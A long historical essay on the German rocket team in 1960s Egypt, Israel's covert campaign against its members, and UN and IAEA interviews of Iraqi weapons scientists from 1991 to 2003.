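In 1954 West Germany promised its allies not to make long-range or guided missiles, but the promise did not cover work by its citizens abroad. At a research institute for jet propulsion in Stuttgart, the director, Eugen Sänger, and three department heads, Wolfgang Pilz, Paul Goercke and Hans Krug, felt underemployed. In 1959 they offered to recruit a team and develop long-range rockets for Egypt, according to The Jerusalem Post's *An atmosphere of near panic*, an extract from Ronen Bergman's 2018 book on Israeli assassinations.

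President Gamal Abdel Nasser readily agreed. He did not want to depend on either the West or the Soviet Union for rockets. Nasser gave the new team test fields, laboratories, luxurious housing and huge salaries, and kept it apart from the rest of the army. Krug stayed in Munich and ran a company that bought parts.

Counts of the Germans in Egypt vary by source and by who was included. *The Advanced Weapons Programs of the UAR and Israel* (1963), an American intelligence estimate, puts the number working on missiles at 10 to 15. (The UAR, or United Arab Republic, was Egypt's official name at the time.) Bergman writes that the leaders recruited about 35 scientists and technicians. Newspapers later gave a figure of 500, which must have included the much larger group building jet aircraft and engines. That group included Austrians, among them Ferdinand Brandner, who ran the engine work and had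 developed aircraft engines for the Soviet Union after the war as a captive specialist. Riegler (2016) examines the Austrians' part in the programme in *Agenten, Wissenschaftler und Todesstrahle*.

The rocket team began testing engines on the ground early in 1961, and most of its first launches that year failed. In July 1962, during celebrations of the tenth anniversary of the Egyptian revolution, Egypt fired four rockets and paraded another 20 through Cairo. The smaller of the two types, the Victor, was a copy of France's Véronique research rocket, and the American analysts noted that the same German had designed both. This was probably Pilz, who had worked for the French after the war. The Victor carried about 60 kilograms and had no guidance system, so it was useless as a weapon.

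The larger rocket, the Conqueror, was more of a threat. The analysts thought Egypt was converting it into a missile that could carry 230 kilograms for about 370 kilometres, far enough to reach Israel. That range was only slightly longer than the V-2's in 1944, and the payload was about a quarter of the V-2's.

Egypt still could not aim the missile. Work on guidance was at an early stage, and the test range had no instruments to record what a rocket did in flight. Many of the best European suppliers were reluctant to sell parts, which made it hard to control quality. A second American estimate, in the Jewish Virtual Library's *John F. Kennedy Administration* (1963), predicted an accuracy of five to ten miles, meaning half the missiles would land within that distance of the target. If the misses followed the usual bell-shaped pattern, equally spread in all directions, fewer than three in a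 hundred would land within a mile. The analysts called the missiles' military value "trifling". They expected high costs and a shortage of competent people to hold the programme back for at least five more years.

The estimate from earlier in 1963 had also called the Egyptian effort "totally dependent on outside assistance". The Egyptians had gained some experience of producing rockets, but they would be unable to continue in the foreseeable future if the West Germans left or if Egypt could not buy parts abroad. This dependence made the German team an unusually good target for anyone who wanted to stop the programme by removing people.

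### Abduction, letter bombs and threats

Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, knew little about the programme before the launches of July 1962. It then found a Swiss employee at the Egyptian airline's Zurich office who let its agents take the mailbags away two nights a week and photograph the contents. On 16 August Mossad's director, Isser Harel, brought Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion an order in which Pilz listed the materials for 900 missiles. Israeli experts feared that Egypt would arm the missiles with chemical or radioactive warheads.

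The order was less of a threat than it seemed. At the payload the Americans estimated, all 900 missiles together would have carried about 200 tonnes, less than a large bomber raid of the Second World War dropped in one night. The Americans also had no evidence that Egypt was developing the special warheads. But the Israelis had just learned that German engineers who had worked for Hitler were building rockets to fire at them, and few governments would have waited for better estimates in that situation.

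Harel concluded, as American analysts did a few months later, that the guidance system was too far behind for Egypt to start mass production and that the project would collapse without the Germans. He decided to kidnap or kill the Germans.

Harel began with Krug because his agents could not find Pilz. In September 1962 a Mossad agent posing as an Egyptian took Krug to a house outside Munich, where others overpowered him. They drove him to Marseille in a hidden compartment of a camper van, sedated him, and put him on a flight to Israel with a group of Jewish immigrants from North Africa. Under harsh interrogation over several months, he described the project's organization and administration, and his interrogators learned more from the documents in his briefcase. He offered to go home and spy for Israel. Harel thought Krug might go to the police instead, and had him shot.

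This is Bergman's account, but the Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Damocles* says that Otto Skorzeny, a former SS officer working with Mossad, killed Krug and that an Israeli team buried him in a forest near Munich. Bergman's account seems more reliable because he quotes both an internal Mossad report on the interrogation and the agent who lured Krug to the house. In both accounts, Mossad arranged his death. Krug ran the programme's European purchasing, so losing him may have hurt the Egyptians more than losing another engineer would have.

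In November, parcels addressed to the rocket scientists exploded in Egypt. According to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency report *Five Killed by Explosives Sent from Germany to Scientists in Egypt*, they came from an address in Hamburg. The explosions killed five Egyptian workers but none of the German scientists whom the sender wanted to kill or frighten. They also badly injured seven people, and a German secretary lost an eye when she opened a letter.

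In February 1963 Hans Kleinwächter, an electronics specialist working on the missing guidance system, escaped an ambush. Soon afterwards Swiss police arrested two men who had met Goercke's daughter in Basel and threatened her to make her father come home. One was an Israeli and the other was Otto Joklik, an Austrian who had been involved in the Egyptian project and had told the Israelis about the supposed radioactive warheads. A Swiss court convicted both men, and Switzerland expelled them.

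The arrests made the campaign public and divided the Israeli government. Ben-Gurion had good reason to avoid a quarrel with West Germany, which was secretly supplying Israel with arms. The agreed deliveries, worth about 200 million marks, included patrol boats, submarines and helicopters (Gray 2016, *Waffen aus Deutschland*). Ben-Gurion disapproved of Harel's operations, and Harel resigned in March.

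The campaign did not stop entirely when Harel left. In early 1965 Egypt arrested Wolfgang Lotz, an Israeli agent who had been living in Cairo as a German. A semi-official Egyptian newspaper, quoted in JTA's *Germans Arrested in Egypt Charged with Being Agents for Israel*, reported that he had confessed to posting a bomb to Pilz. A confession in Egyptian custody is weak evidence about any particular parcel, but the scientists probably remained at some risk for as long as they stayed. Decades later, Israel returned to killing a rival's weapons scientists, this time in Iran and much more systematically.

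The Israelis also appealed to Washington, with little success. An American official suggested in a memorandum of 22 March 1963, included in the Jewish Virtual Library's *JFK & Israel's Nuclear Program* (1963), that Israel's publicity about the Germans reflected real concern but was also an attempt to justify its agents' operations in Europe. Averell Harriman, a senior State Department official, told six worried senators that without the Germans Egypt would depend more on the Soviet Union for missiles and jets. His prediction was sound, but the Washington Post attacked the argument in an editorial, which JTA's *State Department Strongly Criticized for Stand on German Scientists* reported.

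### Why West Germany did not forbid the work

West Germany's 1949 constitution outlawed preparations for a war of aggression, and an act of April 1961 required a government licence to make, transport or sell weapons of war. Gray points out that the act covered a list of finished weapons and ammunition but not components. It did not apply to an engineer who took only his knowledge to Cairo, and a company like Krug's could probably have exported many of the parts as ordinary industrial goods.

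Members of the Bundestag, the West German parliament, tried for about two years to pass a law forbidding German scientists and engineers to work on Egypt's rockets and aircraft. Both main parties discussed it, but no law followed. The government's spokesman, Karl-Günther von Hase, promised a solution but said it must not infringe the basic constitutional rights of West German citizens, according to JTA's *German Rocket Expert Says Nasser Will Be Able to Orbit Satellites*. The foreign minister, Gerhard Schröder, told his American counterpart that it was extremely difficult to forbid Germans to work abroad. In April 1963, in remarks included in the Jewish Virtual Library's *JFK & Israel's Nuclear Program* (1963), President Kennedy said there was "some question" whether the scientists were already breaking German law, but nobody seems to have found a law that settled it.

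West Germany faced a real legal difficulty in stopping the engineers. In 1946 the occupiers could ban whole fields of research by decree and threaten people with death for disobeying, but a democratic government had to justify forbidding a particular engineer to take a job in a country with which West Germany was at peace. It also had to define the forbidden work precisely enough for a court. This was hard because aircraft engines and research rockets have civilian uses, and Pilz's group could say it was building research rockets, since the programme had started that way. Austria was just as passive, and Riegler finds that Austrian diplomats showed little understanding of Israel's position.

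Bonn was also careful because it did not want to provoke Nasser into recognizing East Germany. That restraint ended because of the secret arms for Israel, which by the summer of 1964 included 150 tanks. Arab newspapers exposed the deliveries in October, and Nasser invited the East German leader, Walter Ulbricht, to Cairo. The West German chancellor, Ludwig Erhard, stopped the tank deliveries to try to prevent the visit, but Ulbricht came anyway. In March 1965 Erhard moved to recognize Israel, and ten Arab states broke off relations with West Germany, which left Bonn with little goodwill in Cairo to protect.

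### Why the Germans left

German scientists were still working in Egypt after 1963, although popular accounts often say the attacks had driven them out by the end of that year. JTA's *Five German Rocket Experts Leave Egypt; 500 Still at Work There*, which appeared well after the Basel trial, reports that at least five rocket experts, including Goercke, had returned to West Germany, but also that Egypt had just approved more foreign currency to expand the Germans' work. Pilz stayed until 1965, more than two years after the first parcel bombs, then refused to renew his contract and left Cairo secretly. His lawyer confirmed that no German still held a senior position in the missile programme, according to JTA's *Egypt Loses All Major German Missile Experts; Seeks to Replace Them*.

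The timing makes it unlikely that fear alone drove them away. People frightened off by a bomb usually leave soon after it explodes, but these men worked on for years with guards and high pay. By 1964 and 1965 they had better prospects at home. West Germany had joined a European project to build a satellite launcher and was responsible for one of the launcher's stages, so specialists who had felt underused in 1959 now had somewhere to work. By most accounts the government also helped them find posts in universities and industry. This was an early, informal example of redirection, the practice of paying former weapons scientists to do civilian work so that they have less reason to sell their skills.

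Still, the attacks, in which a colleague disappeared and a secretary lost an eye, probably made those offers of safe jobs in Germany more attractive. They probably also discouraged the replacements Nasser was still trying to recruit when Pilz left. The Basel arrests, though a failure for Mossad, put the Germans' work in the newspapers and made it much harder for Bonn to ignore. It is impossible to say how much the jobs and the danger each contributed, but the jobs came shortly before the engineers left, while the worst of the violence was two years earlier.

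Jungle World, a German weekly, attributes the programme's failure to the Germans' rivalries and incompetence, to Mossad's attacks, and to Egypt's turn towards the Soviet Union, which had more to offer. The first explanation fits the American estimates. The team had no working guidance system before the Israeli attacks began, and it still had none when its leaders went home. If they had stayed, Egypt might have fielded a small number of missiles that could at best hit a large city.

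Egypt's jet fighter programme offers a rough comparison, because Israel mainly attacked the rocket scientists. The fighter programme continued until 1969, when it too ended without a weapon in service after years of high costs. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union was supplying Egypt with fighters that already worked. The rocket programme might well have ended the same way a few years later if Israel had left it alone. Removing the German team seems to have ended it sooner, because Egypt had nobody who could replace them.

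Egypt acquired missiles despite these efforts. The Soviet Union supplied it with Scuds, distant descendants of the V-2, and Egyptian forces fired them in the last hours of the 1973 war with Israel. Egypt had lost the ability to develop its own missile, but that mattered less once a superpower was willing to provide one.

West Germany still had no law for recalling weapons engineers from abroad for a quarter of a century after the rocket team's work ended. Gray writes that in the 1980s West German industry became one of the most important sources of help for the chemical weapons programmes of Libya, Iraq and Iran. According to Jungle World, Germany got something like a recall law only in 1990, after another scandal over missiles for an Arab state.

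## UN questioning of Iraqi scientists from 1991 to 1998

West German engineers also worked for Iraq in the late 1980s, when it was trying to build centrifuges to enrich uranium. UN inspectors spent much of the next decade finding out what the Iraqis had learned from these engineers and what they had worked out themselves. To do this, the inspectors had to question Iraqi scientists who still worked for Saddam Hussein's government.

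### What the Security Council required

In Resolution 687 of 3 April 1991, the UN Security Council gave Iraq 15 days to declare its banned weapons, materials and facilities, which inspectors would destroy or remove. According to *An Overview of the IAEA Action Team Activities in Iraq*, by Garry Dillon and Jacques Baute, who led the team one after the other, Iraq had to give up nuclear weapons, the material and components for them, and any related research, development or manufacturing facilities. In August, in Resolution 707, the Council banned all nuclear activity except the use of radioactive isotopes in medicine, farming and industry, and demanded a "full, final and complete" account of the weapons programmes. In October, in Resolution 715, it approved plans for long-term monitoring.

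Because these resolutions restricted things and activities rather than people, a physicist who had worked on the bomb could stay in Baghdad on a government salary as long as he worked on something else. Iraq later told the IAEA how it had broken up the bomb programme and moved its departments to permitted work. Baute (2004), in *Timeline Iraq*, took the mandate to include access to any individual. The Council made this explicit for UNSCOM only in June 1997, when it demanded, in Resolution 1115, access to any official or other person under the Iraqi government's authority whom UNSCOM wanted to interview.

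Iraq also had to pass laws making the banned work a crime, which would have applied to scientists personally. In mid-1998 Deputy Prime Minister Tariq Aziz was still promising to pass them before October, according to the IAEA's *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions Relating to Iraq* (1998). Such laws would have been little help to a scientist whom Saddam Hussein ordered to break them.

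### Spokesmen and minders

Thousands of people had worked on Iraq's nuclear programme, but at first inspectors met very few who could answer a technical question. Instead, Iraq presented spokesmen whom officials had briefed on each subject. Former IAEA staff recall this in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a conversation recorded for PNNL, an American government laboratory. One remembers the centrifuge spokesman as a decent man who began to sweat whenever he had to give the official line. The inspectors used to tease him and tell him to put his notes away.

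In the summer of 1991 the inspectors had only one design for the Iraqi centrifuge, which somebody had stolen from a German working on the project. Some of the world's best centrifuge experts were on the team, but they could not make sense of certain details in the design. Iraq took two years to produce the man who could explain them, and he did so in five minutes. The former inspector who tells this story thinks early access to the right people would have cut the centrifuge investigation from about four years to four months.

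Iraqi officials often sat in on interviews. *Iraq* (Squassoni 2003), a report for the US Congress, lists these minders among the main problems of the inspections, along with bugged hotels and offices, telephone threats and ransacked hotel rooms. Hans Blix, who ran the IAEA until 1997, said in 2002 that most of the interviews had gone rather well, but that Iraqi representatives had clearly intimidated quite a number of the people questioned. The British inquiry into the Iraq war quotes him in *Development of UK strategy and options, November 2002 to January 2003*. Blix may have missed other cases, because a frightened scientist who had learned his answers well might have seemed relaxed.

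Baute conducted dozens of interviews and made it a rule never to tell anyone "you're lying". When a scientist repeated the official line in front of officials, Baute saw him as doing his job and tried to work out which answers were the scientist's own. A refusal could be just as hard to interpret. Once, Iraqi officials apologized repeatedly because a man Baute had asked to see did not want to meet him. When the man finally came, he berated Baute for the whole meeting, and Baute concluded that the reluctance had been genuine.

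### Checking answers against documents and purchases

Iraq's own files were the best check on what its scientists said. In September 1991 inspectors made surprise visits to two buildings in Baghdad and found trunks full of technical reports. Iraqi officials took the papers by force and returned them about six hours later, after removing the reports on weapon design, according to FAS's *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a collection of extracts from IAEA reports. However, some inspectors had hidden documents on themselves, including a progress report that identified a site called Al Atheer as the plant for developing and producing nuclear weapons. Iraqi officials continued to insist that Al Atheer only studied what a weapon would require, in case anyone decided to build one.

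The inspectors recovered about 1,300 technical reports and eventually established that the programme had issued 1,574. Because they understood how the programme kept its records, they could later press Iraq for the missing reports.

Iraqi officials tended to tell the IAEA only as much as they thought it already knew. The agency complained of this in a briefing that Annan (1997) forwarded to the Security Council in *Letter dated 3 December 1997 from the Secretary-General*. Iraqi officials denied that Iraq's intelligence service had helped the nuclear programme until inspectors showed them copies of Iraqi documents about its secret purchases. Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, who had run the programme, said he needed clearance to answer questions about a government committee set up to limit the damage from Iraq's treaty violations. Iraq then claimed that the committee, which its own officials had first mentioned,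 had never existed. In 1996 another official offered to hand over a file on foreign offers of help. Whenever inspectors asked for it, the person responsible was on holiday or off sick, and in July 1997 they learned that it had been destroyed.

Purchases were harder to hide because the sellers had records too. UNSCOM used purchase records most successfully in investigating biological weapons. It found that Iraq had imported tens of tonnes of growth medium for bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use, and Iraqi scientists could not explain where it had gone. On 1 July 1995, Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents in bulk, though it still denied putting them in weapons. The admission came several weeks before the defection that is often credited with exposing the programme.

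### The German centrifuge engineers

Iraq's centrifuge team had started in 1987 with a machine that ran on oil bearings, because published papers described it well. Dillon and Baute point out that countries with working centrifuge industries had abandoned this type years earlier for Gernot Zippe's. To get beyond the oil-bearing design, the Iraqis turned to people from the West German industry that Zippe had joined in the 1960s.

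In 1987 Iraq bought part of H+H Metalform, a German company whose machines shaped the thin-walled tubes used in centrifuges and missiles. According to exportcontrols.info's *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks*, the company supplied equipment to Iraq's centrifuge and missile programmes and sent experts there. Two centrifuge specialists who had worked for the German firm MAN, Bruno Stemmler and Walter Busse, began advising the Iraqis. Karl-Heinz Schaab, who ran a small engineering company called RO-SCH, joined them.

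In the spring of 1989 the Germans met a group of Iraqi scientists in Berwang, a village in the Austrian Tyrol, because the Iraqis had no visas for Germany. In an account published by ISIS, an American research institute, Schaab recalls that Busse spent most of the meeting answering the Iraqis' questions about making centrifuge parts. Schaab first visited Iraq that June. He writes in *Personal Reflections on Cooperation with Iraq in the 1980s*, published by exportcontrols.info, that he wanted better work for his employees, who often did simple mechanical jobs because business in Germany was poor. The rocket engineers who went to Egypt thirty years earlier had also felt underemployed at home.

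The Germans provided documents as well as practical advice. A German court tried Schaab for treason for supplying classified papers on an advanced centrifuge. With foreign help, the Iraqis built and ran one machine with a carbon-fibre rotor. It could do about 2 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment, a year. Making a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium from natural uranium takes about 200. To make the 20 kilograms that Dillon and Baute give as enough for one bomb, Iraq would have had to run 2,000 such machines for a year, and it had not yet connected even a small group of them.

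The German engineers were useful to investigators because they did not answer to Saddam Hussein. The IAEA had early evidence of their part in the project. In December 1991 Blix confirmed to the Los Angeles Times (1991) that Iraq had received "assistance from Western experts", so inspectors could tell that any Iraqi account that left out foreigners was incomplete. But the Germans had their own reasons to play down their involvement. A court convicted senior officials of H+H in 1994 of breaking export laws, and Schaab's treason case was still going on in 1999. He maintained that the Iraqis at one of his sales presentations were mostly interested in armour plates. Agreement between the German and Iraqi accounts is fairly good evidence, since the two sides had different things to hide.

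Nobody found a comparable witness on the design of the bomb itself. Blix said in *Anticipating Inspections*, a June 2000 interview in Arms Control Today, that he thought the IAEA had never cleared up whether a foreigner had contributed to the design.

### Hussein Kamel's defection

Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, had controlled all of Iraq's banned weapons programmes. When he fled to Jordan in August 1995, Aziz urgently invited the IAEA and UNSCOM to Baghdad before the Iraqi government knew what Kamel would say. Officials there admitted that Iraq had set out to build an arsenal of nuclear weapons and that, after invading Kuwait in 1990, it had begun a crash programme to make a first bomb from the uranium fuel in its research reactors. The centrifuge laboratory turned out to be at Rashdiya, on the edge of Baghdad, as the inspectors had suspected.

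The officials blamed Kamel for hiding all this from the government, and said he had threatened the scientists to keep them quiet. At the end of the visit, the officials led inspectors to a large collection of documents at Kamel's chicken farm. The IAEA did not believe the story, but chose not to challenge it while it was still receiving information.

Kamel met three senior inspectors in Amman on the evening of 22 August. UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995) records about three hours of conversation through an interpreter. He said that Iraq had destroyed all its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its missiles, and that he had ordered the destruction of the chemical weapons himself. (He acknowledged a few minutes later that Iraq had never finished a nuclear weapon.) But Iraq had kept the means to start again, including nuclear blueprints on microfiche, and blueprints and moulds for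 missiles. Officials had asked people in the military industries to take documents home. Two missile launchers were hidden in the same place as computer disks on the nuclear programme. Kamel described keeping the launchers as "the first step to return to production" and told the inspectors to expect "a new war of searches".

Dillon and Baute thought the meeting added little to what they had just learned in Baghdad about the nuclear programme. Kamel's departure had been far more useful than his testimony, because the government could not know how much he would reveal.

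From then on the IAEA could interview all the relevant staff, and the questioning became much more productive. Inspectors could take a technical report to the people who had worked on it and ask what had gone wrong. Some of the reports exaggerated the programme's progress, as reports to superiors often do. The inspectors also wondered for a long time why two teams that should have cooperated had apparently had no contact. The teams hated each other, but Baute believed this only when he sat them at one table and saw it for himself. Over two years of such discussions, Iraq's declaration of its nuclear programme grew from 74 pages to more than 2,000.

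According to Asia Times (2003), Kamel and his brother returned to Iraq in early 1996 after assurances from Baghdad, and Saddam's secret services killed them. Any scientist thinking of talking freely would have noticed the killings.

American officials later used Kamel's defection as evidence against Iraq without mentioning what he had said about the weapons. In August 2002 Vice President Dick Cheney named him as one source for the claim that Saddam had resumed his nuclear efforts. Kamel had been dead for six years by then, and he had told inspectors that the nuclear work had stopped. UNSCOM had kept the interview confidential, but *Iraq's most senior defector*, a BBC report by Gilligan, drew on a leaked copy.

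They also overlooked Kamel's warning that Khidhir Hamza, a former member of the nuclear programme who had left Iraq, was a "professional liar". Hamza later co-wrote *Iraq's Reconstitution of Its Nuclear Weapons Program* (Albright and Hamza, 1998), which found few credible signs that Iraq had stopped seeking nuclear weapons. ISIS's *Iraq's Efforts to Acquire Information about Nuclear Weapons* reports inconsistencies in interviews with Hamza that he never resolved.

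Kamel was also an imperfect witness, since he flatly denied the crash programme that Iraqi officials had just admitted to. People who quote him to show that Iraq had disarmed tend to leave out the blueprints and microfiches, the part of his evidence that matters most for the scientists.

### What the IAEA thought was left

By October 1997 the IAEA was satisfied that it had a consistent picture of the programme. It had destroyed the main buildings and equipment, and by February 1994 it had removed all the weapon-usable uranium. In August 1998 it reported no sign that Iraq could still make such material in useful amounts, but said that Iraq retained a "considerable intellectual resource", meaning the trained and experienced people who had worked on the secret programme. Kelley (2023), a former inspector, concludes in the history *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that the destruction in the early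 1990s had been complete.

UNSCOM's final accounts dealt mostly with things it could count. In its last major report (United Nations, 1999), UNSCOM acknowledged that the annexes on each type of weapon do not cover research and know-how in depth.

The IAEA designed its monitoring on the assumption that Iraq already had the knowledge to exploit any nuclear material or technology it could get, according to a press release in Disarmament Diplomacy's *IAEA Interim Report on Iraq Nuclear Programme* (1998). It did not propose to do anything to the scientists themselves, but inspectors would watch for the materials, equipment and buildings they would need. They took samples of air, water and vegetation, flew radiation surveys, and visited factories without warning. In the year to August 1998 they made 473 monitoring inspections at about 180 places.

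Inspectors also routinely interviewed nuclear staff at work, which was the closest they came to monitoring the scientists. Interviews were sometimes delayed because people were unavailable or had left government jobs for private companies. The IAEA admitted that it could not guarantee that it would detect a small group of centrifuges or weapon design work done on a computer. This seems a reasonable risk, since a design is useless without fissile material, and making that material requires a large plant. The greater danger was that Iraq might buy enough enriched uranium for a bomb, because its designers could then have started work on the weapon immediately.

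Missile engineers' expertise was harder to neutralize because Iraq could still legally make missiles with a range of up to 150 kilometres, which kept its design teams together and in practice. Kamel described two engineers developing rival versions of the same short-range missile. In January 1993, according to a press digest on acamedia.info, UN officials said Iraq had gathered all its best rocket specialists at one research centre, possibly to resume work on longer-range missiles. UNSCOM began inspecting the centre every day.

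David Albright and Kevin O'Neill of ISIS argued in November 1997 that the Security Council should require Iraq to let its nuclear scientists leave without fear of reprisal, and two months later they called for resettling them abroad, as ISIS's *Iraq* records. The Council did not take this up. In August 1998 Iraq stopped cooperating with any investigation of its past nuclear programme, which ended even the inspectors' workplace interviews. On 16 December the inspectors left, just before American and British air strikes, and for almost four years neither the IAEA nor the UN's other inspectors could check where the scientists were or what they were working on.

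## Interviews in private and abroad under Resolution 1441

Iraq let inspectors return in the autumn of 2002, when the United States was openly threatening to invade. In December 1999 the Security Council had replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, a commission led by Hans Blix that dealt with chemical and biological weapons and missiles. The IAEA, now under Mohamed ElBaradei, still dealt with nuclear weapons. On 8 November 2002 the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441, which gave both bodies far stronger rights to question scientists than inspectors had in the 1990s. The inspectors had about sixteen weeks in Iraq to use these rights.

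### What the resolution allowed

Paragraph 5 of Resolution 1441 required Iraq to give inspectors "immediate, unimpeded, unrestricted, and private access" to anyone they wanted to interview. The inspectors could choose how and where to hold interviews, inside or outside Iraq, and could help interviewees and their family members travel. They alone would decide whether to admit an Iraqi observer. They also had a right to the names of everyone who worked or had ever worked on Iraq's chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes. The United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in ‘Material Breach’ of Disarmament Obligations* (2002) has the full text of the resolution.

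The United States and Britain had asked for even more in their first draft, which CASI, a British group that campaigned against sanctions on Iraq, published. In that draft, interviews "shall" take place without Iraqi observers, and any of the Council's five permanent members could recommend whom to question and on what conditions, and receive a report on the results. In the final text, interviews "may" take place without observers, any UN member can make recommendations, and the results go to the whole Council. The softer wording left inspectors free to accept a witness or a tape recorder if they could not get an interview otherwise, and the two bodies later used that freedom differently.

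Interviews mattered because Iraq said it had destroyed its weapons and many of the records in 1991 without inspectors present, which often left the people who had done the work as the only evidence. In January 2003 John Scarlett, a senior British intelligence official, reminded Sir David Manning, Prime Minister Tony Blair's foreign policy adviser, that UNSCOM had found interviews extremely important, particularly on biological weapons, where it had little other evidence. According to Britain's Iraq Inquiry, Scarlett thought that well-run interviews could expose gaps in Iraq's cover story and that Iraq was worried about this. The Americans were even keener on interviews, and the Foreign Office had told Blair the previous November that they were "putting great weight" on the power to question people without minders, and abroad if necessary.

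Resolution 1441 bound the Iraqi government, but ElBaradei pointed out in January that the IAEA had no authority to force anyone to give an interview. If a scientist declined, the inspectors had no way of knowing whether he had decided for himself or followed an order.

### From refusals to interviews

Inspections resumed on 27 November, and at first the inspectors concentrated on buildings. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, noted that the inspectors had not yet used their new powers over interviews. They talked to scientists and technicians at work during surprise visits, as their predecessors had done. For a private interview, they had to invite someone and could not be sure that person would come alone.

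UNMOVIC also needed to know whom to invite, so in December it asked Iraq for names. The reply left out people whom Iraq had listed in earlier declarations. Blix complained to the Security Council on 27 January that Iraq had supplied about 400 names for the biological, chemical and missile programmes, whereas UNSCOM had interviewed or identified more than 3,500 people (United Nations, *Security Council Briefed by Chief UN Weapons Experts on First 60 Days*, 2003). Iraq added about 80 names after talks in Baghdad and was still adding more in March, when one list for the chemical programme alone had 183. Britain gave the inspectors a database of some 6,000 people, but the database contained little information on what any of them had done since 1991.

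By mid-January only the IAEA had held formal interviews, two in all, and both men interviewed had asked for Iraqi officials to be present. On 20 January, after two days of talks with Blix and ElBaradei, Iraq promised to "encourage" people to accept private interviews.

The encouragement had no visible effect that month. According to a joint statement from the two inspectorates (IAEA (2003)), a team flew by helicopter to a former uranium plant at Al Jesira on 25 January to interview a man in private. He declined, so they questioned him in front of an official from Iraq's monitoring directorate, whose representatives had come on the same helicopter. Two days later, a man UNMOVIC had invited to the Al Hayat Hotel in Baghdad arrived with an official and insisted on having a witness.

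The inspectors' spokesman announced on 28 January that UNMOVIC had asked to see 16 Iraqis in private, then corrected the number to 13 the next day. UNMOVIC had made 16 requests, but it had asked three people twice, once before Iraq's promise and once after. None of the 13 had agreed to an interview on UNMOVIC's terms.

The first three people to drop their refusal of private interviews did so on 6 and 7 February. UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003) records that Iraq announced their change of mind just before Blix and ElBaradei returned to Baghdad for more talks. A week later, Saddam Hussein issued a decree against making or importing banned weapons, which inspectors had been requesting since the 1990s. According to UNMOVIC, the decree applied to people and companies in the private and mixed sectors. Iraq's weapons programmes had belonged to the state, and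 UNMOVIC asked for clarification.

After the first three interviews, the people UNMOVIC invited switched from asking for a witness to asking for a tape recorder. UNMOVIC refused, but the IAEA had allowed taping in the five interviews it had held by 18 February, the inspectors' spokesman told Reuters. UNMOVIC had good reason to refuse, because Iraqi officials could check every word on a tape afterwards. But a scientist with no weapons to hide could still want a recording, because without one he could not prove what he had told foreigners in private if the police later accused him of disloyalty.

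UNMOVIC got most of its interviews in the last weeks before the war.

| Date in 2003 | Private interviews UNMOVIC had sought | Interviews it had obtained |
|---|---|---|
| 28 January | 16 requests to 13 people | 0 |
| 28 February | 28 people | 3 |
| 7 March | 38 people | 10 |
| 18 March | 54 interviews | 14 |

The figures for 7 March come from a speech by Blix published on the website Al-Bab, and the final figures come from the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*. Some rows count people and others count interviews, so the success rates are not strictly comparable. At one point in March, UNMOVIC had held nine private interviews since 28 February, and another five had fallen through because the scientists insisted on conditions. The interviews were substantial. UN News' *UN officials conduct 3 more private interviews* reports that one senior scientist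 answered questions for about four hours and a missile expert for about two and a half.

The timing suggests that the Iraqi government decided when scientists could talk. Three people changed their minds together just before the February talks, and seven accepted in the week before Blix's briefing of 7 March. Individuals weighing their own safety would not normally change their minds in groups just before diplomatic meetings. Squassoni reports that Iraq appeared to discourage private interviews at first and gave way by mid-February. If the government was controlling access, it had probably also told people what they could say. Blix said on 7 March that it was difficult inside Iraq to be sure that nobody was influencing a witness.

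### What the interviews produced

The IAEA did better than UNMOVIC, partly because it accepted less privacy. According to the IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003), the agency used its new powers to interview 17 people at places it chose, and it also chose the people. The first interviewees insisted on having an Iraqi observer present. Later ones agreed to come alone but wanted the interview taped, and eventually two people spoke alone and unrecorded. The agency found most of these interviews significantly helpful.

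The IAEA also had a better list to work from. Iraq gave it the names and current workplaces of 430 key technical staff from the old nuclear programme, including most of the important people. The agency used the list and the interviews to trace the group that had worked on centrifuges between 1987 and 1991. Fewer than a third of the group's staff remained at the company that had succeeded it, and the agency concluded that the core group of experts had largely dispersed.

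This was probably the most important thing inspectors learned about Iraqi weapons expertise before the war. The engineers who had left still knew what they had known in 1991, but Iraq would have had to bring them back together or train others. They had left during a decade when sanctions impoverished the country and the government could not openly employ them on centrifuges, and no inspector or foreign government had removed them.

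The IAEA could also check what people told it against a large archive and physical evidence. American officials believed that the high-strength aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for centrifuges, but Iraqi engineers said they were for copying a conventional rocket. Inspectors visited the rocket workshops, took samples of the tubes and read the purchase contracts. They found no evidence that Iraq had intended the tubes for anything else. Recording an interview of this kind does much less harm, because a lying engineer has to invent measurements and suppliers that match the files.

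UNMOVIC had a harder job because it needed witnesses to the 1991 destruction of chemical and biological weapons, which was often undocumented. Iraq eventually gave it 31 lists of personnel, five of which named people who had handled or destroyed banned materials. Some had helped destroy anthrax, whose fate was one of the largest gaps in Iraq's account, but the inspectors left before they could question these people. Blix told the Security Council in June that UNMOVIC had managed to see only "a handful" of the many people who Iraq said had helped destroy the weapons (Blix (2003), in *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council*).

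The inspectors also wasted some opportunities. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned*, which covers the inspections of both the 1990s and 2002 to 2003, admits that interviewers often asked vague questions in the hope that an answer would give them a lead, which did not work well. Interpreters could not always convey exact meanings, some recordings were unintelligible, and inspectors who compared notes afterwards found they had understood the same answers very differently. Inspectors also had to phrase questions so that a small mistake would not put the scientist in danger. Scarlett had reported in January that Britain feared both bodies lacked the expertise to interview people effectively, and the fear seems justified.

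### The dispute over taking scientists abroad

Nobody left Iraq for an interview under Resolution 1441. On 7 March Blix said he would request such interviews "shortly". The IAEA had already settled where to hold them, whom to invite, and what guarantees of asylum people would need, but inspections stopped before it held any. In the last few weeks of inspections, it did interview three Iraqi exiles who were already living abroad.

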